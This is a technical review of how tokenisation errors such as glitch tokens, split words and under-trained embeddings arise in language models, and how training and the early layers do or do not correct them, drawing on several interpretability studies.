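# Persistence of input tokenisation errors through training and generation in language models

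## What is a tokenisation error, and what would it mean for one to persist?

Tokenisation splits text into pieces called tokens, each with its own number in a fixed list, the language model's vocabulary. The program that does the splitting is called the tokeniser. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. The model receives only the numbers, so what it can do with a piece of text depends on what it learned during training about the tokens that represent it.

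This matters when a small change in the text produces different tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fort awesome" and "fortawesome". Given "fort awesome", a model describes a library of icons. Given "fortawesome", which has its own token, the same model describes a game about building forts. When the researchers encode "fortawesome" as a different series of tokens, the model describes the icon library again. The paper also cites individual users' bug reports and forum posts about glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

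Such errors would matter less if something later corrected them. The layers of the network, later rounds of training, or the generation of the answer might do this. Judging whether they do requires some knowledge of how text is split into tokens and how a model uses them.

### How a tokeniser cuts text

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual method of building a vocabulary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from a data-compression algorithm to handle words outside a translation system's vocabulary. Systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a workaround for any others. BPE starts from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats.

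Jurafsky and Martin (2025) run the procedure on a six-word corpus, "set new new renew reset renew", in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. The table follows "renew" through the procedure, with a dot marking the space before the word.

| Pair joined | Occurrences | "renew" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | · r e n e w |
| n + e | 4 | · r e ne w |
| ne + w | 4 | · r e new |
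| · + r | 3 | ·r e new |
| ·r + e | 3 | ·re new |
| · + new | 2 | ·re new |
| ·re + new | 2 | ·renew |

Merging the space with "new" affects only the separate word "new", so "renew" doesn't change in that row. Real tokenisers go through tens of thousands of merges and end up with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

To encode a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often each pair occurs in that text. The same text therefore always yields the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text is non-canonical. For example, "·re" followed by "new" would be a non-canonical tokenisation of "renew". Retokenisation means replacing the canonical sequence with a non-canonical one, as Tang and colleagues did with "fortawesome".

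Words that never occurred in the sample cause no breakdown. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokeniser that has learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" encodes the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er". Most current tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and since a byte has only 256 possible values, every text has some encoding. Decoding the tokens gives the original text back. (Some tokenisers first standardise details such as unusual characters, in which case the standardised text comes back.)

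Tokenisation normally loses no text, so "error" needs a different definition. A tokenisation error is a mismatch between the token sequence and what the model has learned to do with it. It therefore depends on both the tokeniser and the model, and results from Tang and colleagues support this. They tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on three tasks: repeating the string, spelling it, and counting its characters. They classed an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 share a tokeniser with 128,256 entries. The version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fails on 22,026 of them, and the version with 70 billion fails on 15,878. The tokens are identical, so the difference must come from the models.

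The definition of failure also moves the numbers a good deal. If only the repetition task counts, the totals fall to 11,733 and 10,049.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Transformers* as a stack of similar layers between an input table and an output step. The input table holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The model first looks up each input token's embedding by its number, so token 4000 selects row 4000. The row is the same wherever the token occurs, and any information it contains about spelling or meaning comes from training.

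From then on, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding (plus, in the simplest designs, a vector that marks the position), and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has two main parts. Attention gives each position a weighted sum of information from itself and the positions before it, with larger weights where the match is closer. The feed-forward part, or MLP, is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the vector xᵢ at position i into hᵢ like this:

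yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

hᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and it moves it only from earlier positions to later ones. If a word consists of three tokens, the vector at the first token never receives information from the other two. Joining the pieces into one word, known as detokenisation, therefore has to happen at a later position.

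After the top layer, the model scores the vector at the last position against a table of output vectors, again one per token, and converts the scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Many models use the same table for input and output, so a badly learned row can affect both how the model handles a token in a prompt and whether it can produce that token. Jurafsky and Martin add that the residual stream mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and the following token in the highest ones, so a correction in a very late layer may come after the model has started to predict the next token.

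### The stages of training

Training sets the values in the embedding table and everywhere else in the network. It commonly runs in four stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, then trains the base model on example instructions and responses. Conventional SFT scores only the response tokens (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*), so it gives the model no direct practice in predicting the instruction tokens.

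Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as the tests for a computer program. Developers vary this sequence, and some leave stages out.

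The tokeniser is in place before pre-training begins, and developers normally don't change it afterwards. Later training stages can change what the model does with a token, but the tokeniser still splits text in the same way.

### Five kinds of error

Some tokens are under-trained, meaning they occurred so rarely in the training text that the model hardly learned their vectors. A likely example is "rastructure", which has its own token in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The token is an intermediate step in the merges that build "Infrastructure", and it presumably seldom appears on its own. Tang and colleagues found that it fails their tests. But some glitch tokens may not be under-trained. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each of their ten models fail only the character-counting task, which could reflect a general weakness at counting letters. They answer that at least 80% of each vocabulary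 passes that task, so the problem seems to be largely with particular tokens.

A tokeniser may split a word into pieces because it is mistyped or rare. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, includes "doctor" mistyped as "doctro" among its test cases. One wrong character can turn a familiar whole-word token into an unfamiliar combination of fragments, and such noise tended to affect tokenisers that favour whole words more than those that use smaller pieces throughout. Tokenisers also split correctly spelled words when the text they were trained on contained too little of the language. Jurafsky and Martin show a Spanish recipe sentence whose 16 words become 33 tokens, with "hondo" (deep) split into "h" and "ondo", while no word in the English translation is split. Splitting a word does no harm in itself if the model has learned to combine the pieces. Sennrich and colleagues introduced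 splitting to help with rare words, and observed that their translation models worked well even when words were split more finely than necessary.

A token can also hide the letters or digits inside it. A question about how often "r" occurs in "strawberry" concerns letters, but the model receives token numbers. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) groups this problem with sensitivity to typos and to length variations as the "curse of tokenization". Numbers are affected too. Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, and the groups do not line up with thousands and millions. When Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no change to its weights. Much of the original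 failure therefore came from how the tokeniser split the numbers, since the model could already do many of the sums.

The partial token problem occurs when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. Most English word tokens include the space before the word. If a user types "The capital of France is" and then a space, that space becomes a separate token, though in ordinary text it would be part of the token " Paris". A lone space followed by "Paris" is rare in training data because the tokeniser normally merges the two, so the model can assign the natural continuation a lower probability.

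The last kind arises because one text has several possible token sequences. Zheng and colleagues give the example of " cat", which can be a single token, a space plus "cat", or a space plus "c" plus "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a model trained in the usual way has received only the canonical one as input. Non-canonical sequences occur when researchers deliberately retokenise a text or when a model generates "c" and "at" separately. If software then decodes that output and encodes it again, the resulting tokens can differ from those the model generated, a mismatch known as retokenisation drift.

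### Three senses of persistence

An error can persist through the layers of one forward pass, a single run of the network from embeddings to prediction. It enters at the embedding layer as an uninformative vector or an odd sequence of tokens. In this sense, the error ends if the residual stream at a later layer carries the information that a well-learned token would have supplied. Checking this requires access to the model's internal activations. A correct answer is only indirect evidence, since the rest of the prompt may have supplied the meaning.

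An error persists through later stages of training if the model, after SFT or RLVR, still mishandles a token sequence that the base model mishandled. The counts from Tang and colleagues come from finished models, so they show that many errors are present at the end of training, but not how many errors the later stages removed.

An error can also persist through the text being generated. Each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so a misreading may carry on into the rest of the answer or fade as normal text accumulates. There is some evidence for both. Tang and colleagues took passages containing a glitch token, replaced it with better-learned pieces, and measured how well the models predicted the next 32 tokens, which were the same in both versions. The replacement reduced the prediction loss on those tokens by 3.8% on average, so the glitch token had been impairing predictions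 well past its own position. The passages were written in advance, though, so the test does not show what the models would have written themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that models given unusually tokenised prompts keep more of their accuracy when they answer freely than when they must pick an option directly. They suggest that the model's own, normally tokenised words help it recover, but this remains a hypothesis.

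An error can end in one of these senses and continue in another. Zheng and colleagues gave base models instructions split into single characters. One instruction said the user liked hosting guests and asked for a recipe. The reply began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued with misspelled, repetitive text about enjoying having guests at home. The model had evidently recovered at least part of the meaning, so much of the error was gone on the input side, but it persisted in the output. The researchers' explanation is that base models treat the odd tokens as misspellings and continue in the same style, whereas models that have gone through SFT respond fluently to the same kind of input. The opposite happens with "fortawesome", where the model may write well-formed sentences about building forts but has still misidentified what the user asked about.

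## Why does training leave some tokens badly represented?

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins first described glitch tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping the embeddings of GPT models by similarity and looking for the token nearest the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

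They then prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, retested the few thousand suspect tokens on ChatGPT, and found 374 problem tokens. About 133 of these led to stalling, insults or unrelated words. The other 241 were often fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the strange tokens were almost absent from the model's training data. Many looked like Reddit usernames, online-shop code or game logs. Such text could have been in the sample used to build the tokeniser but missing from the more carefully selected text used to train the model. They also noticed that these tokens' embeddings lay close to the average of all embeddings, but had no good explanation. The way training updates the embedding tables explains at least part of this pattern.

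### What one training step changes

Let h be the vector at the top of the network for one position in the training text, and wⱼ the output vector of token j. The score of token j is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

zⱼ = wⱼ · h

The probabilities follow from the scores:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) sets out the loss for this kind of output layer. If c is the correct next token, the loss is

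loss = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_c

which is the same as −log p_c. It is small when the model gives the correct token a high probability. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves each vector a small step the opposite way. Differentiating with respect to wⱼ gives

gradient for wⱼ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) h

where yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The total gradient is the sum of this expression over all positions in the batch of text.

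Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives " Paris" a probability of 0.6, " London" 0.1 and some unseen token 0.00001. With learning rate η, a plain gradient step adds 0.4ηh to the output vector for " Paris". It subtracts 0.1ηh from the vector for " London" and 0.00001ηh from the vector for the unseen token.

Other sentences will push the output vector for " London" in the opposite direction, but none will do this for the unseen token, because its yⱼ is 0 at every position. All its updates point away from the hidden vectors that the model produces, and every other unseen token gets nearly the same updates. Their output vectors therefore drift in a shared direction, which lets the model give all of them very low scores. Low scores are correct for predicting the training text, where these tokens never come next, but they become a problem when a user asks for one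 of the tokens.

The gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, partly compensates by dividing each update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this scales up the embedding updates for rare words relative to those for frequent ones. They argue that this scaling is one reason embeddings crowd together in a common direction.

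The input table works differently, because the model only looks up the rows for tokens that are present. The gradient for the input embedding of token i is

gradient for eᵢ = Σ (gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector at t), over positions t where the token is i

The gradient for a token's input embedding is a sum over the token's occurrences. If the token never occurs, the gradient is exactly zero, and Adam's rescaling cannot change that. If the token occurs 50 times in training, its input embedding gets 50 contributions, while its output vector gets one at every position in the text. Each of those 50 can be informative, since it reflects how the token affects later predictions in the same passage, but there are very few of them.

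### When one table does both jobs

A model with tied embeddings uses the same embedding table for input and output. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

In a model with tied embeddings, the row for an unseen token still changes during training. The input side contributes no gradient, but the output side contributes one at every position, which moves the row from its random starting point into a direction shared by tokens that never come next. If the token later appears in a prompt, the network starts from a vector that training has shaped only to make the token improbable. Other unseen tokens have similar vectors, so the network has little information to distinguish them.

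Tying also affects well-trained tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied tables with the separate input and output tables of similar untied models. The tied tables were more like the output tables than the input tables. The paper attributes this to output gradients dominating early in training. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias, which supports that explanation.

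### What remains of an unseen embedding

In an untied model, the only thing that can change the input embedding of an unseen token is weight decay. This is a common training technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In its usual form with Adam, each step multiplies a weight by

1 − (learning rate × decay strength)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the embedding has shrunk to 0.99997^100,000 of its initial size, or about 5%. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the effect. If the learning rate averaged 0.00015 in this example, the embedding would keep about 22% of its initial size.

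Weight decay shrinks the token's embedding without changing its direction, leaving a smaller copy of its random starting vector. If the developers exempt embeddings from decay, the random vector stays at full size. Either way, the vector contains no information about the token's spelling or meaning.

Models differ in how weight decay affects the embeddings of tokens unseen in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that untrained tokens had input embeddings near zero in version 1.7 of the open model OLMo, which was trained with weight decay on the embeddings. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and embedding size did not help identify its untrained tokens. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only the weights in use at each step, so the embeddings of unseen tokens remained small but clearly above zero. Land and Bartolo suggest that these choices could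 also affect how well a model learns rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic tests of this in recent language models.

After pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning all reach the input table through the same lookup. If the text in one of these stages doesn't contain the token, the gradient for its input embedding is again zero, so that stage cannot repair the embedding. It may change the layers that process the embedding, but without examples of the token, it doesn't train them to handle it correctly. In a tied model the row does change, but only through further updates that make the token less probable.

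A token in the instruction can receive a gradient even when fine-tuning computes the loss only on the response, because the predictions in the response depend on that token.

### Finding the tokens in the weights

These traces of training let researchers look for under-trained tokens without knowing what text a developer used. For untied models, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length (or norm) of their input embeddings, treating the shortest as the most likely to be under-trained. For tied models, they average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure how closely each token's vector points in the direction of that average.

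They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with highly repetitive prompts, which would make a normal token a very likely continuation. They count a candidate as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

OLMo's training data is public, so the method could be checked against actual token counts. The indicators closely followed how often each token had occurred. Testing every eligible token in OLMo confirmed 191 as badly represented, fewer than 20 more than testing only the top 2%. The shortcut therefore missed few of the tokens that the test can detect.

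Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, though some models fell outside that range. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
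| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |

The results support Rumbelow and Watkins's guess about the source of the problem. GPT-NeoX's tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses essentially the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and 178 failed. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser and has about three times as many confirmed failures as GPT-2 XL. The test confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a failure in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

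Besides a mismatch between datasets, BPE merges can leave behind under-trained tokens, like "rastructure". In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is left over from building " TheNitromeFan". A single document can also add tokens if it repeats a string often enough. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to one document showing how long a Java variable name can be. The two Gemma models in the table share a vocabulary but have very different counts, so how each model is trained also matters.

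Developers could run these checks before releasing a model. Even so, *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes under-trained tokens as seldom identified.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found that about 936 tokens in OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss weights had very short embeddings, with a norm of around 2. Finke concludes that these tokens probably did not occur in training and that weight decay shrank them. Most are reserved tokens or bytes that never occur in valid text, which fits this explanation because they had little chance of appearing in the training text. However, a reader commented that the explanation assumes untied embeddings and a particular form of weight decay, so a short embedding is not certain evidence that a token was absent from training.

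Finke also found Chinese gambling and adult-website phrases among the tokens with unusually *long* embeddings. When he asked OpenAI's models to translate 50 such tokens and name their language, they consistently recognised some and failed on many others. He has no firm explanation for the long embeddings, but a search for only short embeddings would miss these failures.

In another case, Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat a glitch token that is the Abkhaz word for "population". The model answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similar meaning suggests that the model had learned something about the token, but not enough to reproduce it.

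### Why some counts are so much higher

In an October 2026 preprint covering ten post-trained models, Tang and colleagues report far more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo. Between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of the vocabulary fails at least one of their repetition, spelling and length-counting tasks. For Llama 3.1, the figure is 17.17% at 8 billion parameters and 12.38% at 70 billion. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 0.43% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the preceding release, whose vocabulary is the same size.

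The additional tasks explain part of the difference, since a model may be able to repeat a token but not spell it. Across the ten models, 265,098 tokens fail at least one task and 146,079 fail repetition, so about 45% of the failing tokens pass repetition but fail spelling, counting or both.

That still leaves 9.1% of the vocabulary failing repetition in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, about twenty times the share that Land and Bartolo confirmed in its predecessor. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two groups test repetition:

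- Land and Bartolo test only the most suspicious 2% and not the whole vocabulary, so they could not have confirmed more than 2,540 tokens in Llama 3. They also leave out tokens that contain incomplete characters.
- Tang and colleagues require the answer to match the string exactly. If a model turns "bsite" into "website", the token fails. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. A token with a probability of 30% is normal by their standard, but the model may still output something else when asked to repeat it.

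Counts for Mistral-7B show how much this matters. Tang and colleagues found 3,058 tokens that failed repetition in version 0.2, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 in version 0.3. The change of version could explain some of the nearly sixtyfold difference, but hardly all of it.

Land and Bartolo's count is a cautious estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained, while the broader count includes any token that causes trouble in at least one simple task, whatever the reason. A rate of 17% therefore doesn't mean that 17% of Llama's vocabulary was almost unseen in training. It also doesn't mean that 17% of ordinary text is affected, since many of these tokens are presumably rare.

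### Trained tokens that fail in unusual pairs

A token that occurs often enough in training can still fail in an unfamiliar setting. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies tokens that contain only part of a character.

An unaccented English letter takes one byte, but a Japanese character usually takes three. Byte-level tokenisers merge bytes that often appear together, regardless of where a character begins or ends. As a result, one token can end with the first two bytes of a character, and another can begin with the third. In the phrase "サーミ能", the tokeniser splits the character "ミ" this way. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of these incomplete tokens.

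An incomplete token can only occur next to tokens that supply the missing bytes, so it appears in training with a limited range of neighbours. Its stray bytes may also belong to many unrelated characters. Jang and colleagues suspected that models learn to rely on the neighbouring token to interpret an incomplete one.

To test this, they joined pairs of incomplete tokens that together mix scripts, a combination unlikely to appear in training text. They used Land and Bartolo's method to select tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, so that under-training would not explain the results. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with nearly the same training rank. They also re-encoded the original phrases to keep every character whole. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it with any of three prompts.

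| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete pairs | Same phrases as the incomplete pairs, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 79% | 26% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Command-R | 56% | 9% | 57% |

The low failure rates for complete pairs suggest that an odd combination of tokens is not enough to cause the problem. In the last column, keeping the characters whole produces a longer, non-canonical sequence, yet four of the five models handled it better. In those models, much of the failure comes from the incomplete tokens rather than the strangeness of the phrase. Command-R is the exception. Jang and colleagues suggest that its much larger vocabulary may have affected how it learned these tokens, but they did not test this.

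The phrases are artificial, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. The ranking of "well-trained" tokens is also estimated from the model's weights, not from how often the tokens occurred. Still, the results show that many training examples may not be enough if they cover only a narrow set of contexts.

### An unfinished prompt that resembles a glitch

Some strange responses to short strings have causes other than badly represented tokens. Tang and colleagues cite forum posts as evidence of glitch tokens in current models, including *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026). That post reports that the words "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, made Claude Opus 5 produce text that looked like another user's prompt. Hruss first thought the model was leaking private messages, but later concluded that it was treating the input as an unfinished prompt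 and continuing it, as a base model would.

Tests of a related case in July 2026 support this reading. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes more than 1,300 calls to the model, many with little more than a Markdown symbol as input. Three hyphens, which mark a dividing line in Markdown, often produced a whole story or essay. When the input was the start of a file header ending in "layout: post", some responses began with "_id" or "_title", turning the last word into "post_id" or "post_title". The model had evidently processed the input correctly and was continuing it from exactly where the text ended.

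Changing the surrounding instructions also stopped the behaviour. With no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), three hyphens led to a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a system prompt that described a chat with a user, they led to a document in none of 24 attempts, and the model responded with a request for clarification. The hyphens were the same in both conditions, which suggests that the cause is ambiguity about whether the input is a message or an unfinished document. The experiment was informal, Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and the input was not the exact text from the forum post. Even so, the post is poor evidence that Opus 5 has a badly trained token.

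## How do the early layers join the pieces of a split word?

Even when well trained, the embeddings of a split word's pieces may carry no hint of the whole word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokeniser splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so a model that handles the word correctly must build its meaning from them in its layers. The earliest position where it can do this is "astern", the last piece, because attention only passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

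Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named this process detokenisation in *Softmax Linear Units*. They had altered the MLPs of several language models to make individual units (neurons) easier to interpret. In the early layers, many neurons responded to multi-token words. One was active on "ing" when the preceding token was "Trend". Near the output, some neurons did the reverse. One was active on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers". The researchers found these cases by inspecting text examples and described their picture of the layers as very preliminary.

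In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed individual layers from models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept most of their accuracy when any one middle layer was removed, but removing the first layer ruined their predictions. Early layers also gave more of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers did. Both results fit the idea that early layers combine neighbouring tokens, but they concern text in general. To see how these layers join the pieces of a split word, we need to look at the vector at the last piece.

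### What the vector at the last piece contains

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the input embedding closest to the vector at the last piece and checked whether it belonged to the whole word. The match rate rose after the fourth layer and peaked at over 80% around layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, the vector matched in at least one layer.

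They also introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting letters. At the best layer, the vector matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. The network therefore repairs many typos internally, but much less reliably than it rejoins the pieces of a correctly spelled word.

In another test, Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the pieces of real words to make nonwords. A simple classifier distinguished the real words from the nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last piece. Using the second-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%. If the model were only recognising tokens that often occur together, the second-last piece should have worked nearly as well. The researchers conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of known words that is larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary.

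As the whole word becomes readable at the last piece, the pieces themselves become harder to read. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at a single position. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They call this token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole.

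When a probe fails, some of the information may still be present in a form the probe can no longer use. Erasure is also unreliable for identifying individual words. The researchers used it to extract a word list from 500 Wikipedia articles and recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Fewer than half were multi-token words or names, and the method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles.

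### How attention finds the other pieces

Before the last piece can represent the whole word, it needs information from the right earlier tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the source of this selection in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, without running any text through it. They studied the first attention layer, which has 12 heads, units that work in parallel with their own weights. Each head computes a score for how strongly position i should attend to an earlier position j. The researchers broke the score into six terms, one of which depends on how well the two tokens go together:

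token term = (eᵢ W eⱼ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of the current and earlier token, W is a matrix of the head's weights, and the two σ values rescale the result.

For the token "iens", they calculated this term against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the head numbered 7, the highest score went to " sap", as in " sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The head's scores also predicted which token pairs are common in web text, with an average AUROC of 0.88. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.)

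Two other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, the terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong with the current one. This can't be the full explanation, since a single-token word also has close neighbours but doesn't need joining to them. Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model reduces this attention for whole words.

Kaplan and colleagues found that in the first two or three layers of Llama 2 7B, the second piece of a two-token word attended to the first piece much more strongly than a single-token word attended to the token before it. In later layers the pattern reversed, which suggests that the model collects the pieces early and makes little use of them afterwards.

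### Measuring whether the model rebuilt the word

These studies place the joining in the early layers, but they don't establish what attention and the MLP each contribute, or why some splits fail. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated both questions by changing vectors inside the model. For their main experiments, they took 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B and ran each through the model once as that token and once as two pieces, with no surrounding text.

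Their measure of success is canonicity:

canonicity = (s · w) / (|s| |w|)

Here s is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and w is the residual stream at the single token. Both come from the second-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. The formula is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

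Low canonicity means that the effect of the split persists through almost the entire network. Busigin and Pinter number layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer and Layer 30 is the second-last of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers.

When a split has high canonicity, the model is also more likely to predict the same next token as it does for the unsplit word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), compared with 24% for the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

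The model handles one split of the word "advanced" but fails on another. When the researchers split it as "ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions stay close to those for the single token, with continuations such as "technology". When they split it as "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", even though this split keeps a familiar word whole. It has apparently treated "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

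The table gives other examples, chosen from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst split.

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity | Top prediction after the whole word | Top prediction after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 | in | ights |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 | household | ation |
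| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 | , | 8 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 | out | ie |

Splitting a word between its meaningful parts doesn't guarantee that the early layers will join the pieces, since "show" + "n" fails and "sh" + "own" works. A single letter at the end isn't the only cause of failure, since "cr" + "ied" also fails.

### Attention and the MLP do different jobs

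To separate the effects of attention and the MLP within a layer, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that succeed with splits that fail. In one set of pairs, the last piece is the same. For example, "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has 0.48. Since the second token is "or" in both runs, any difference in the MLP's input at that position must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there.

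In the other set, the words share a first piece. "Folder" and "food" are both split after "fo", but "folder" has a canonicity of 0.94 and "food" has 0.51. Attention can draw on the same first piece in both runs, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

The researchers then used activation patching. They copied a vector at the second position from the successful run into the failed run, let the failed run continue, and measured how close the final vector came to the successful word. If they patch "err" + "or" with a vector from "po" + "or", for instance, the result should move towards "poor". They report how much of the gap this closes:

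gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

For pairs with different first pieces, copying the output of Layer 1 attention raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. This closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap. No other single component at any layer had as large an effect on these pairs. Copying an MLP output closed at most 28% of the gap, at Layer 2.

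When the last pieces differ instead, copying the Layer 1 attention output closes only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs are almost the same in both runs. Copying the Layer 1 MLP output closes 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Several controls support this account:

- Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap, and copying an unrelated MLP output closed 12%.
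- The same attention patch had little effect on ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap there, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.
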